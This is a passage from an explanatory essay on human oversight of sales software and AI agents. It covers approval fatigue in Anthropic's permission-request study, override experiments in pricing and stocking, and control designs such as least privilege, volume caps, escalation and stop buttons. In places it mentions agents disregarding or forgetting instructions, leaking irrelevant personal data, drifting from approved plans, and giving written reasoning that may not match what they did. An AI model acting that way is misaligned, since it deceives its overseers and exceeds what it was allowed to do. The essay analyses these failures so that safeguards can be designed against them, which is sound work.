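Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, and Marta would reach her fiftieth draft before ten in the morning.

Anthropic also tested the same commands on a second piece of software that blocks risky actions automatically. It stopped 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the software let through. Together, the software and testers would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check added very little to the automatic one.

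Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the software blocked in the same test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing to lose. Marta would surely read an email to her best customer more carefully than they did, though perhaps not her two-hundredth email to a stranger.

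No group in the study judged the commands without an agent, so we can't tell how many testers trusted the agent, how many were bored and how many didn't recognise the danger. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included such a comparison group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), a simulated flight experiment. People without a computer aid did better at monitoring than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The effect is therefore much older than language models.

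In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone is little evidence of whether they read the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless. To find out, one has to plant a bad item, as the experiment did. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before a longer piece of work. People may pay more attention to a larger question that comes up less often, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted.

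Many users stop approving actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, though The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that even they leave more than 90% of the steps alone. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. It concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

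Sales work may suit this method badly. Programmers can run code to see if it works, and can usually undo a change. In the same study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared to be irreversible, but Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example. Marta can interrupt an agent halfway through a list of 300 emails, but that doesn't undo the ones it has already sent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions taken through the interface and sales for no more than a few per cent, so sellers may behave differently from the people studied so far.

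### "A person approved it, so a person decided"

An employer whose manager approves everything can still offer an argument that his approval settles the matter:

1. A person approved the proposal before it took effect.
2. He was able to refuse it.
3. By approving it, he expressed a judgement about this proposal.
4. Someone who can refuse a proposal, judges it and lets it through has decided the matter.
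5. So a person decided.

An employer can usually prove that a manager approved a decision, because the software records the click. Whether the manager could have refused it depends on more than a "reject" button. A manager who has 12 seconds per item, or whose director counts his overrides, can reject one bad proposal but not all of them.

The argument usually fails at its third premise. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command. Some may have misjudged it, but it's hard to believe that most of them read it, thought about it and found it acceptable. A click is evidence of a judgement only if the person would probably have made a different choice if the proposal had been bad.

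Even the fourth premise needs a limit, since a person can choose only from the options he is shown. The software shows Marta's manager 40 leads and hides the other 60. He hasn't decided to hide those 60, however carefully he examines the 40.

A manager who approves something unread has decided to trust the software in general, but hasn't decided whether Jonas or Marta should get this customer. The employer could reply that approving it unread is still a choice, like signing a contract without reading it. The law does normally hold people to their signatures, but mainly to protect the other party, who relied on the signature. Here Marta needs the protection, and she signed nothing. The manager may well deserve blame for not reading, but that makes him responsible for failing to decide.

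An employer can test the third premise by taking a sample of past proposals, swapping the two sellers' names in half of them, and asking the manager to review the sample without telling him about the swaps. If he confirms the swapped proposals as readily as the real ones, his approval isn't affecting who gets the leads. Frequent agreement alone wouldn't show this, because the software's proposals may be good. The ICO made a similar distinction in 2019 when it warned, according to Data Protection Report, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs.

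### Checking a sample instead

Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks a person's ability to monitor the agent and intervene is what matters. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this view, but a calculation for Marta's outgoing email supports part of it.

Suppose 3% of her 300 daily drafts contain a fault, which makes 9, and she has one hour to review them. If she checks all 300 at 12 seconds each and catches 5% of the faults, like the testers late in their sessions, she finds about one every two days. If she instead picks 60 drafts at random, she can give each a full minute. Those 60 contain 1.8 faults on average, and if she catches 80% of them because she is reading properly, she finds about 1.4 a day, three times as many. Checking every draft would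 find more only if she caught more than 16% of the faults at 12 seconds each.

Either way, more than seven faulty emails a day go out. The sample is more useful for what she can learn from it about the other drafts. After a week she has read 300 drafts carefully and found about seven faults. If five of them come from using last year's price list, replacing the list will prevent most of the faults in the other drafts too. Someone who clicks through 300 drafts a day is less likely to notice the pattern.

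But a random sample is poor protection against a rare and serious mistake. If one draft a month reveals another customer's price, a 20% sample will miss it at least four times out of five. Marta would need to read every draft that mentions a price, or her employer would have to block such drafts in the software.

Sampling is also inadequate for reviewing decisions about people. The ICO's draft says that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked. This seems right for a decision like dismissal, since a manager who checks one case in five does nothing for an employee wrongly dismissed by software in one of the other four.

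Lead routing is different because the split over many months matters much more than any single lead. Marta's manager could review each seller's record once a month, set their share of the next month's leads, and let the software distribute leads within those shares. At 15 minutes per seller, this would take him two and a half hours a month instead of 33, and he would be making the choice that affects their pay. Whether this would satisfy the ICO depends on what the ICO regards as the decision. If it is the monthly share, a person has made it, but if each lead is a separate decision, the manager still has 1,000 to review.

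## Whether overriding the system helps

A manager overrides the software when he replaces its output with his own choice, for example by giving a lead to Marta when the software proposed Jonas. Human review means little unless he can do this, but his choice may still be worse than the software's.

Overriding the software also takes more effort in some systems than in others. Some pricing tools set a price that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Others only recommend a price, and the seller's own price stands unless she accepts the recommendation. Companies commonly use both arrangements, according to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025).

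### Why people reject a recommendation

The best reason to override the software is information it lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example from 1954, a model may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but it has no record that he broke his leg that day. Similarly, Marta may know from a phone call that a customer's machine has stopped and that he will pay extra for a part by Thursday. If nobody has entered the call in the CRM, the software will price the order like any other.

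People also override software when their goal differs from the one it was designed for. The business school magazine IESE Insight reports that managers at the fashion chain Zara ignored an algorithm when they were focused on inventory. If the software is designed to maximize profit and a manager wants to clear the stockroom, the software's price for a coat can differ from the manager's without either price being a mistake. Better data won't resolve the difference, because someone has to choose which goal to pursue.

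Habit and self-interest are worse reasons to override the system. At a consumer electronics company that IESE Insight also mentions, managers overrode the software's recommendations more than 80% of the time, and the magazine names a general reluctance to change as one of the biases involved. Self-interest can look like good judgement. If Marta is one sale short of her quota, a discount that costs her employer 1,000 may still benefit her, and she can say that the customer would not have bought otherwise.

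People can also fail to follow a recommendation that is better than their own choice. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment in a vending machine business, where workers were on average reluctant to take an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock. They became more willing once the algorithm used their own forecasts.

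*Sales Force Behavior, Pricing Information, and Pricing Decisions* (Elmaghraby, Jank and colleagues, 2015) analysed how salespeople at a grocery distributor responded to a tool that recommended price changes. Their behaviour fitted a model in which a seller first decides whether to change the price and then by how much. They did not adopt the recommendations blindly, and a recommendation's influence depended on the customer and the seller. The study doesn't establish whether sellers were right to depart from the recommendations, which takes an experiment.

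### Prices from a model of the seller

*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024) reports such an experiment at an American aluminium retailer with 17 salespeople. The company sells thousands of products, often cut to order, and has no price list. Each seller sets the price of each order.

For each seller, the researchers fitted a linear regression to her past prices. It estimated how much weight she gave to factors such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer's identity. The model then calculated what she would normally charge for a given order. It did not search for the most profitable price, because the researchers left out whether customers had accepted her prices.

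A model that copies a seller's pricing could improve on the seller's own decisions because it prices similar orders consistently. People price them differently from one day to the next, perhaps because the last customer was rude or the morning went badly. In Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), Netzer says that people are good at working out how to price but "not very good at repeating things in a consistent way".

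The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 lines, where each line is one product in a quote. A seller first entered her own price. For a random 58% of quotes, she then received an email with the model's price. For the rest, she received a similar email without it. In both groups, she could keep or change her price before the customer saw it.

The company's average gross profit (the price minus the cost of the metal) was $94.16 per line without the recommendation and $105.11 with it, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report as an 11% increase. The gain came from customers accepting more lines, 50.2% with the recommendation compared with 43.3% without it. The profit on each accepted line didn't change significantly.

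Sellers rarely followed the model's price recommendations. They moved their price in the recommended direction on 19.5% of lines, but sellers who reconsidered their price without seeing a recommendation did the same on 14.1%. The recommendation therefore changed the seller's price on perhaps one line in 18. One seller said she had already "put a lot of thought into pricing the quote". Many thought that the tool might help their colleagues but that their own customers were different. Sellers also followed the recommendations less the day after customers had accepted many of their quotes.

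The 11% gain is a little puzzling because sellers changed so few prices. They kept their original price on about three quarters of the lines with a recommendation, and customers accepted 51.9% of these. In the other group, customers accepted 45.4% of the lines with unchanged prices. Better pricing can't explain this difference, since the prices stayed the same. Sellers who saw the model's price may have kept their own mainly on the more promising quotes, but with so few changes this could hardly explain the whole difference. Chance probably contributed to the gain, and eight days of data are weak support for the $1.4 million a year that the researchers extrapolate from it.

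The experiment also hints that sellers were sometimes right to go against the recommendation. Sellers who saw it moved their price in the opposite direction on 101 lines, and customers accepted 57 of these (56%). When sellers moved away from the model's price without having seen it, customers accepted only 34% of the lines. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that a seller who goes against explicit advice often has private information about the customer. They call this speculation, since the sellers chose which lines to change.

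The company's records also contain evidence that sellers acted in their own interest. Sellers earned a base salary plus a percentage of their monthly gross profit. The percentage depended on whether they reached targets of $50,000, $60,000 or $80,000 and whether their branch reached its own target. In the last ten days of the month, sellers still short of their target charged slightly less than their models' prices, and those who had passed it charged slightly more. The average profit per quote was $170 before sellers reached the target and $206 afterward. Sellers apparently cut prices to earn the bonus, although the cuts didn't raise the company's profit.

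### How a second model decides who sets the price

In the experiment, sellers decided when to follow the model. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then designed a system that makes this choice itself, and tested it by simulation on past quotes. It works as follows:

1. The model of the seller calculates a price for each past quote, next to the price she really charged.
2. A separate model, fitted to customers' past decisions, estimates how likely the customer was to accept each of the two prices.
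3. The expected profit of each price is the price minus the cost, multiplied by the probability of acceptance. Suppose an order costs the retailer 1,000. If the seller charges 1,500 and has a 50% chance of a sale, her expected profit is 250. If the model charges 1,400 and has a 70% chance, its expected profit is 280.
4. A random forest learns to predict the difference between the two expected profits. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the order weighs more than 500 pounds. It uses only facts about the order, the customer and the metal market.
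5. When a new quote comes in, the system predicts whose price would bring more profit. It sets the price itself if the prediction favours the model, and otherwise passes the quote to the seller.

The random forest assigned 68% of 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016 to the pricing model and 32% to the sellers. Sellers tended to do better on quotes with several products and on unusually light, heavy, cheap or expensive orders. Pricing every quote with the model would have raised expected profit by 4.9% over the sellers' own prices, while using the random forest's split would have raised it by 7.8%.

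The random forest has no data on the customer's broken machine. It sends orders to sellers based on the kinds of order where they tend to do better than the model, so a routine order from a desperate customer will probably go to the model. The simulation may also undervalue what sellers know. The researchers corrected their estimates statistically for prices that respond to unrecorded facts about demand, but this correction can capture what a seller learns on a phone call only indirectly.

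They also tried a simpler rule that compares the seller's price with the model's. The system uses the model's price if the two are close and hers if they are far apart, on the assumption that small differences are noise and large ones reflect something she knows. This raised expected profit by 6.7%, almost as much as the random forest did. The result fits a 2005 study of sales forecasts by Nikolopoulos and colleagues, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite, in which large adjustments by experts improved a statistical forecast and small ones did not. However, the rule saves the seller no work, because she still has to price every order.

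The company's chief executive sorted most of the sellers into a more expert and a less expert group. Replacing the sellers' prices with those of their models raised expected profit by $14.85 a quote in the less expert group and $5.21 in the more expert group. Weaker sellers also gained more from the software in Liu's experiment with lead scores. Returning some quotes to the sellers then added $9.17 a quote in the more expert group and $3.42 in the less expert group. These figures give some support to letting only the best sellers override prices, but they come from 18 people.

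### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

Companies have tested overrides of stocking decisions as well as prices. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, worked with a car parts retailer whose software recommended which parts its stores should stock. Merchants, the corporate buyers responsible for stocking, could overrule it. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a random 15% of its stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85%. This let the researchers compare the profit from each part under both decisions.

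On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the merchants did better than the software with parts whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature or declining ones. A part for a recent car model has little sales history for the software to use, while a merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road and which component tends to fail first. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records probably contain most of the relevant information, and a merchant is more likely to make a good recommendation worse.

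Other forecasting research has reached similar conclusions. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research with data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Their overrides could do harm when others pressured them or when their incentives differed from the company's. Managers seem to override more often where they have more to add, but people are not very selective when left to themselves. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes research in which the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old part.

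### Blocked discounts at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it with a bigger one. The managers often know about new fashions before the sales data reflect them. But they always propose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm can charge more where demand is stronger. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so managers could hardly consider each country separately.

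*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. Each group contained similar products, so that shoppers who switched from one dress to another would not distort the comparison. The managers didn't know the first experiment was running. For that experiment, Zalando ranked the managers' discounts by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and tested only the worse half. In the second experiment, it blocked every override in the chosen groups.

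| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Only from the half expected to do worse | All |
| Effect on prices | 30% higher | 14% higher |
| Effect on number of sales | 65% lower | 39% lower |
| Effect on revenue | 60% lower | 38% lower |
| Effect on Zalando's profit | 237% higher | No statistically significant change |

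The effects in the last column are for products that managers had tried to discount, about 7% of product-country combinations. The 237% makes the effect look larger than it is because it is calculated from a small base. With the managers' discounts in place, one half of the products in the first experiment made a profit on average and the other half made a loss, which partly cancelled out the profit.

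The second experiment showed that abolishing overrides altogether would have been a mistake, though a company that had run only the first might have done so. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but by too little to rule out chance. They recommend using the same margin prediction to let the good overrides through and block the rest.

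Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, which presumably helped them run an experiment on this scale. Their finding that people sometimes beat the company's algorithm doesn't look like advertising for it. However, two weeks is a short time in fashion. Managers often discount a product because they expect to have too much of it, and a coat that Zalando doesn't sell at a low price in October may be even harder to sell in March.

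### "Overrides lower profit, so remove them"

An average loss from overrides, as with the car parts, doesn't justify a sales director banning them. Suppose sellers override 100 prices a month, and 60 of the overrides lose 50 each while 40 gain 50 each. Banning them all would raise profit by 1,000. A filter that sorts good overrides from bad ones correctly 70% of the time would block 42 harmful overrides and 12 helpful ones, raising profit by 1,500. In this example, any filter that is right more than 60% of the time is better than a ban.

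In the aluminium experiment, sellers had the final say on every price, so the 11% measures the value of advice they could refuse, not the effect of banning overrides. The 4.9% estimate for taking the decision away from sellers comes from a simulation.

That estimate works out at about $10 a quote and leaves out rare, large errors. Suppose the software misplaces a decimal point and offers a $20,000 order for $2,000. If that happened once in every 1,800 quotes and the customers accepted, the losses would cancel the gain. A seller who looked at the price would almost certainly stop the quote. A minimum price in the software would also stop it and costs less than a person's time, but someone has to foresee an error to write a rule against it.

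Removing overrides may also make the software worse over time. The consultancy Charles River Associates summarises an analysis in which managers' overrides changed the demand data a pricing algorithm learned from. Early overrides helped by improving what the algorithm learned, and later ones were most valuable when they corrected its errors. The aluminium retailer's models depend on people even more, because they learn from sellers' prices. If the sellers stopped setting prices, each model would keep copying how its seller priced metal in 2017.

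The experiments were also short compared with the time people need to change their habits. At one pharmacy chain, an eight-day experiment would have found no effect from letting store managers set prices, because the managers only began to do so after two months, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*.

The aluminium retailer, the car parts retailer and Zalando all measured their own profit. At the aluminium retailer, sellers' pay depended on gross profit, so they may have gained as well, but the researchers don't report what happened to their pay. A seller heading for $55,000 in gross profit would pass the $60,000 target if the gross profit on all her quotes rose by 11%. But the company was considering a website that would show customers the model's price and send only the remaining orders to a seller. If the company stopped crediting her for the 68% of quotes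 that the model priced, its profit could rise by 7.8% while she lost most of her commission.

Profit is an even poorer measure for decisions about who gets which lead. Suppose a rule gives Jonas 120 leads and Marta, who is equally good, 80. If the manager overrides it and splits the leads evenly, the company's average sales stay the same but Marta earns 500 more a month. An experiment like Zalando's would show no benefit from the manager's overrides, and the company's analysts might recommend abolishing them to save his time, even though they make the split fairer.

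The pricing tools in these experiments all date from before 2025 and gave the seller a single number to judge. Salesforce's agent, which is built on a language model, proposes a deal stage along with a reason and lines from a transcript. The written reason might help Marta notice that the agent has no record of yesterday's phone call, or it might lead her to drop a correct objection. An employer can't tell from the pricing results which is more likely.

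### When an override is a favour

An override can create unfairness as easily as it corrects it. Suppose the manager goes running with Jonas and likes him. In one month he overrides the software on 12 leads, giving 10 to Jonas and 2 to Marta. If each lead has a 10% chance of a sale, she loses 400 in commission on average. He can defend each choice, because Jonas once worked in that industry or got on well with that customer's colleague. A routing rule at least treats two sellers with the same record alike, regardless of whom the manager likes.

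This objection is hard to answer because private knowledge is both the best reason for an override and the best excuse for one. Such knowledge isn't in the record, so nobody can look up whether the manager really had it. The same problem arises when a seller gives one customer a better price than another. She may have sensed that the customer was about to leave, or she may find it easier to be generous to people who remind her of herself.

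A pattern of overrides is easier to judge than a single one. If the manager's 12 overrides were as likely to favour Marta as Jonas, a split of 10 to 2 or wider in either direction would occur only about 4% of the time. A split that wide doesn't prove favouritism, since Jonas may know more of these customers, but it is a good reason to ask. Requiring the manager to give his reason before he knows how the sale turns out would also make it harder for him to invent one afterwards.

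Removing the override wouldn't necessarily remove the favouritism, because software can learn it. The aluminium retailer's models include a term for each customer, estimated from what the seller charged that customer in the past. If a seller regularly undercharged a friend's company, her model would undercharge it too, without the occasional exceptions she might make. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer say that their method reduces inconsistency over time but doesn't necessarily correct systematic faults in a company's pricing.

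Overrides of prices and of lead assignments should therefore be treated differently. When Zalando's managers discount a dress, the company's money is at stake, and it can reasonably block discounts it expects to lose money. When a manager assigns leads, the sellers' income is also at stake. If Marta's employer ended the manager's overrides because they weren't profitable, it would also remove the human involvement that may keep the routing outside Article 22.

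## Designing software that keeps the seller in control

A seller controls sales software to the extent that she can limit what it does beforehand, intervene while it acts, and reverse or correct the result. If Marta's software agent is about to offer a customer 20% off, a preset cap on discounts can block the offer, or she can reject it herself if the software holds the draft for her approval. Once the customer has accepted, she can only ask him to release her from the offer.

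Different people often hold these powers. An administrator sets the limits, Marta has a stop button, and only her manager can take back a lead the software gave to Jonas. So a seller can have very little control over software that gives its buyer plenty.

### Limits on access, volume and promises

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives detailed advice on limiting agents. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to do them. An agent that can edit only the "next step" field, but decides for itself when to edit it, has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. Marta would hardly need to supervise it. Limiting an agent's action-space therefore reduces her work, whereas limiting its autonomy usually means she has more to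 approve.

The usual way to limit what an agent can do is least privilege, which means giving it only the tools and data its task requires. Marta's follow-up agent needs her own leads and the current price list, but not what Jonas's customers pay. Without access to those prices, the agent can't disclose them. Agents do pass on information that is irrelevant to their task. When Google and three Singaporean agencies tested an agent on applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required.

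Least privilege fails when the information an agent needs appears alongside information it shouldn't have, as in an email thread where a colleague mentions another customer's discount. Permissions also tend to accumulate as people add tasks. An employer can test these limits as the consultancy Knovel did for the property company CDL. Knovel logged in with accounts restricted to one area of the business and asked increasingly indirect questions about the others, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

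IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Contrary to this advice, Salesforce's pipeline agent has wider access than the sellers. The software hides the details of a recommendation from anyone who isn't allowed to open the records behind it, which protects the records but somewhat reduces the seller's control. Suppose a note from the legal department leads the agent to propose moving Marta's deal back a stage. If she isn't allowed to open the note, she can't judge whether the proposal is right. Gong and colleagues don't explain whether, in autonomous mode, the agent may change a field because of records that the seller can't see.

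Every agent also needs a named owner, so that someone notices when it goes wrong and it isn't left running by mistake. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tying it to a person or department, and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular user. With that record, Marta also wouldn't have to answer her manager's questions about a deal stage that the agent changed. But an employer can easily name the wrong owner, for example by choosing Marta because her name is on the emails when an administrator controls the settings. She would then be blamed for the agent's mistakes without being able to change how it works.

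Volume caps limit how far one mistake can spread. HubSpot's limit of 1,000 emails a day is far more than Marta can check, whereas a cap of 60 would match the number of drafts she can read properly in an hour. A cap doesn't prevent a single disastrous email. Separate caps for Marta's agent and Jonas's agent also don't stop both from contacting the same customer on the same day, so it helps to cap messages per customer as well.

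A list of forbidden commitments might include discounts above 10%, guaranteed delivery dates and exclusive rights. An employer can write the list into the agent's instructions or build it into the agent's tools. IMDA prefers building it into the tools, because an agent may disregard or "forget" an instruction. It describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Each month, the head of human resources issues a new authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Hardware outside the agent checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything beyond it. A sales manager could authorise discounts for a quarter in the same way.

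This is harder with email than with payroll, because the agent can promise a discount without entering it in a price field. A quoting tool that rejects discounts above 10% won't stop the agent from writing "we can knock a fifth off". A second model could check each email for promises, but it will miss some. Alternatively, the software could block any email in which the agent has typed a price itself, and let the agent attach only quotes produced by the quoting tool.

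Some limits have to come from the seller. Only Marta knows that she promised not to approach her former employer's customers, so she needs a place to enter their names. A colleague shouldn't be able to remove a name without telling her. IMDA suggests letting users add their own limits to the organisation's.

Developers can also limit the information an agent uses. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, found that its agent for answering security questionnaires gave wrong answers when it used expired documents. The developers added version and expiry dates to the documents and let the agent use only current ones, rather than telling it to be careful. The same change would keep last year's price list out of Marta's emails.

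### Granting autonomy one field at a time

Salesforce expects employers to automate the less sensitive fields first. That order makes sense because a wrong deal stage distorts the forecast, which is worse than the few minutes wasted by a wrong "next step".

According to IMDA, the IT company Dayos used a similar method for requests to its own support desk. It rated each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. In sales, the corresponding groups might be call notes, quotes within the price list, and contract terms.

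Staged autonomy can go wrong when an administrator decides whether to let the agent act without review. Suppose sellers accept 98% of the deal stages the agent proposes, and the administrator concludes that it is 98% accurate and switches off the review. If the sellers were clicking without reading, the acceptance rate reflects their fatigue rather than the agent's accuracy, and their inattention has led the administrator to remove them from the process. A better test is to have someone who hasn't seen the proposals work out the correct stage for a random sample of deals. If the agent's stage is right in all of 150 cases, its true error rate is probably below 2%.

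That result holds only for the version tested. IMDA recommends a new review when the underlying model changes, and a full review when the agent gains autonomy. An employer also has to ask who a field is sensitive for. An administrator may regard the stage of a small deal as routine, but it is sensitive for Marta in the week of her pay review.

### What the seller sees before she approves

The simplest way for a seller to intervene is to approve or reject a draft. This prevents any mistake she recognises, but it fails if she doesn't read the draft or can't tell what is wrong with it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists two common design errors in its documentation. One is sending every action to a reviewer regardless of risk. The other is showing the reviewer the proposed action without the reasoning, data or likely consequences.

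Salesforce avoids the second error by giving a reason and citations with each recommendation. The citations are probably more useful, because they let Marta check the customer's own words. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, and a fluent explanation could persuade her to accept the wrong stage.

A citation can't show Marta what the agent missed. Salesforce's agent reads only recent threads, so it may cite a friendly message from last week and miss an older one in which the customer ruled out buying before January. A line such as "latest call included: 3 October" would let Marta see at once that yesterday's call was missing.

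Marta also needs to know what her approval will do. CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, explains complicated commands in ordinary language before the user approves them. In IMDA's example, it says that a command will back up a database and leave the original unchanged. A sales agent could tell Marta that accepting a new stage will raise her forecast by 4,000 and that her manager will see it on Monday.

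### Agreeing on a plan first

Marta could review one plan for all 300 drafts instead of approving each one. In this approach, which designers call co-planning, the agent proposes its steps and the user edits them before it starts. The plan might list the recipients, the offer, the price list and the date of the last follow-up. In ten minutes, she could remove her former employer's customers and forbid discounts, which she would otherwise have to catch one email at a time.

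IMDA thinks editing a plan may be more productive than simply accepting or rejecting it. Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than they reject single commands, but this doesn't show that their objections improve the work.

An agent can also drift from a plan after the user has agreed to it. Software can prevent some of this drift automatically, for example by refusing to send to anyone who isn't on the approved list. Checking that email number 212 still has the tone Marta asked for is much harder, so she would also need to read a few of the finished emails.

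### Unusual cases, delays and the stop button

Escalation means the agent handles ordinary cases and passes unusual ones to a person, so the seller can focus on the emails that need attention. The pricing system simulated with the aluminium retailer's data did this, pricing routine orders itself and returning the rest to sellers.

Escalation depends on recognising what is unusual. The agent that offered 20% off had found an old email in which a colleague did the same, so it may have classed the offer as ordinary. Fixed triggers, such as any discount, any complaint or any deal above 20,000, are safer where an employer can write them. The software should also check what has changed since the last approval. CodeBuddy's rules let a user approve one type of command permanently, but a suspicious addition to it requires fresh approval. Similarly, Marta might approve a template permanently but still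 want to see any email in which the agent has added a sentence about price.

Someone must also decide what happens if Marta doesn't answer. AWS recommends a time limit for responding and a second reviewer for when the first is unavailable. IMDA advises that the software refuse the action by default if nobody responds. Otherwise an unusual offer could go out because she was on holiday.

A send delay reverses that default, since the email goes out unless she stops it in time. It suits low-risk messages, and it lets her fix the mistakes that people notice just after pressing a button. But it doesn't help with mistakes she learns about only from customers. Suppose the agent sends one email every two minutes, all with the wrong price, and the first customer points this out 20 minutes after receiving his. By then, about ten customers have the wrong price. If the software holds each email for half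 an hour, the first complaint also arrives half an hour later, so about ten customers will still have received the wrong price.

A better design would send ten emails, wait a day for replies, and then send the other 290. The mistake would then reach only ten people, even if Marta is in a meeting when the complaint arrives. IMDA similarly advises introducing agents of any kind to experienced users or in lower-risk systems first.

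A stop button prevents further harm once someone has noticed a problem. It can't recall an email, and it may leave a job half finished. If Marta stops the agent after it has sent a quote but before it has recorded the price, the CRM will show no quote, and Jonas may send the same customer a different one. So the button should also produce a list of what the agent has and hasn't done.

A seller who stops the agent must be able to do the work herself. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks, and may no longer know how to do a process by hand when the agent fails. A seller who has never written a quote without the agent can hardly risk stopping it, and neither can one whose quota assumes that the agent is running.

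### When an approval step is worth its cost

Each approval takes time, so a company needs a way to decide which actions should wait for one. Let *p* be the probability that an action contains a mistake, *L* the loss if the mistake gets through, *c* the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and *k* the cost of reviewing one action.

Without review, the average loss per item is *pL*. With review it falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, but every item now also costs *k*. Review therefore pays when

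*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*.

Suppose 2% of the agent's emails contain a mistake that costs 200, and Marta catches half of them. Reviewing an email then saves 0.02 × 200 × 0.5 = 2.00 on average. If a review takes her a minute and her time is worth 36 an hour, it costs 0.60, which is less than it saves. If she gets tired and catches only a tenth of the mistakes, the saving falls to 0.40, which is less than the review costs. She has to catch at least 15% of the mistakes to break even.

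| Item | Loss per mistake | Share caught | Saving per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, attentive reviewer | 200 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Email, tired reviewer | 200 | 10% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| CRM note | 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Deal stage, employer's loss only | 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Deal stage, with the seller's loss | 100 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

All these inputs are invented, and every row assumes mistakes in 2% of items. For CRM notes, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 0.10 in losses per note. It makes more sense to let the agent write the notes and give Marta an easy way to correct them. Approving 100 notes would cost 60 and prevent losses of at most 10. Correcting the two wrong ones would take about two minutes, or 1.20, once somebody had spotted them.

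The last two rows differ only in whose loss counts. A wrong deal stage may cost the employer 5 in wasted time. It may cost Marta another 95 on average, because some of the mistakes happen just before her pay review. An employer that counts only its own loss will remove the approval step, even though the step is worth keeping when her loss is included.

The cost of reviewing can also fall on the seller when the employer should bear it. If Marta works only on commission, her employer pays nothing for an extra hour of reviewing, so it may ask her to approve far too much. She would spend that hour protecting the company from bad discounts instead of selling.

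The formula leaves out the harm that review can do. If waiting for approval delays every email by a day, one customer in 100 buys elsewhere as a result, and each lost sale costs 50, the delay costs another 0.50 per email. The attentive reviewer is still worth having, but her net benefit falls from 1.40 to 0.90.

Automatic checks also change the result. If software blocks three quarters of the faulty emails before Marta sees them, *p* falls to 0.5% and her review saves only 0.50, which is less than it costs. But the remaining mistakes may be the expensive ones. If they cost 1,000 each on average, her review is worth 2.50 and is justified again. An employer should therefore estimate the loss separately for different kinds of email, because an overall average can hide the few that are worth reviewing.

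### Correcting what the software has done

To be useful in a dispute, a log has to record what the agent did, which data it used, which version of the software was running, and who, if anyone, approved the action. The log doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it can show who or what made it. IMDA advises keeping logs that nobody can delete, but concedes that agents produce so many entries that organisations struggle to get anything useful out of them. If only administrators can open the log, Marta has to ask someone else what was done in her name.

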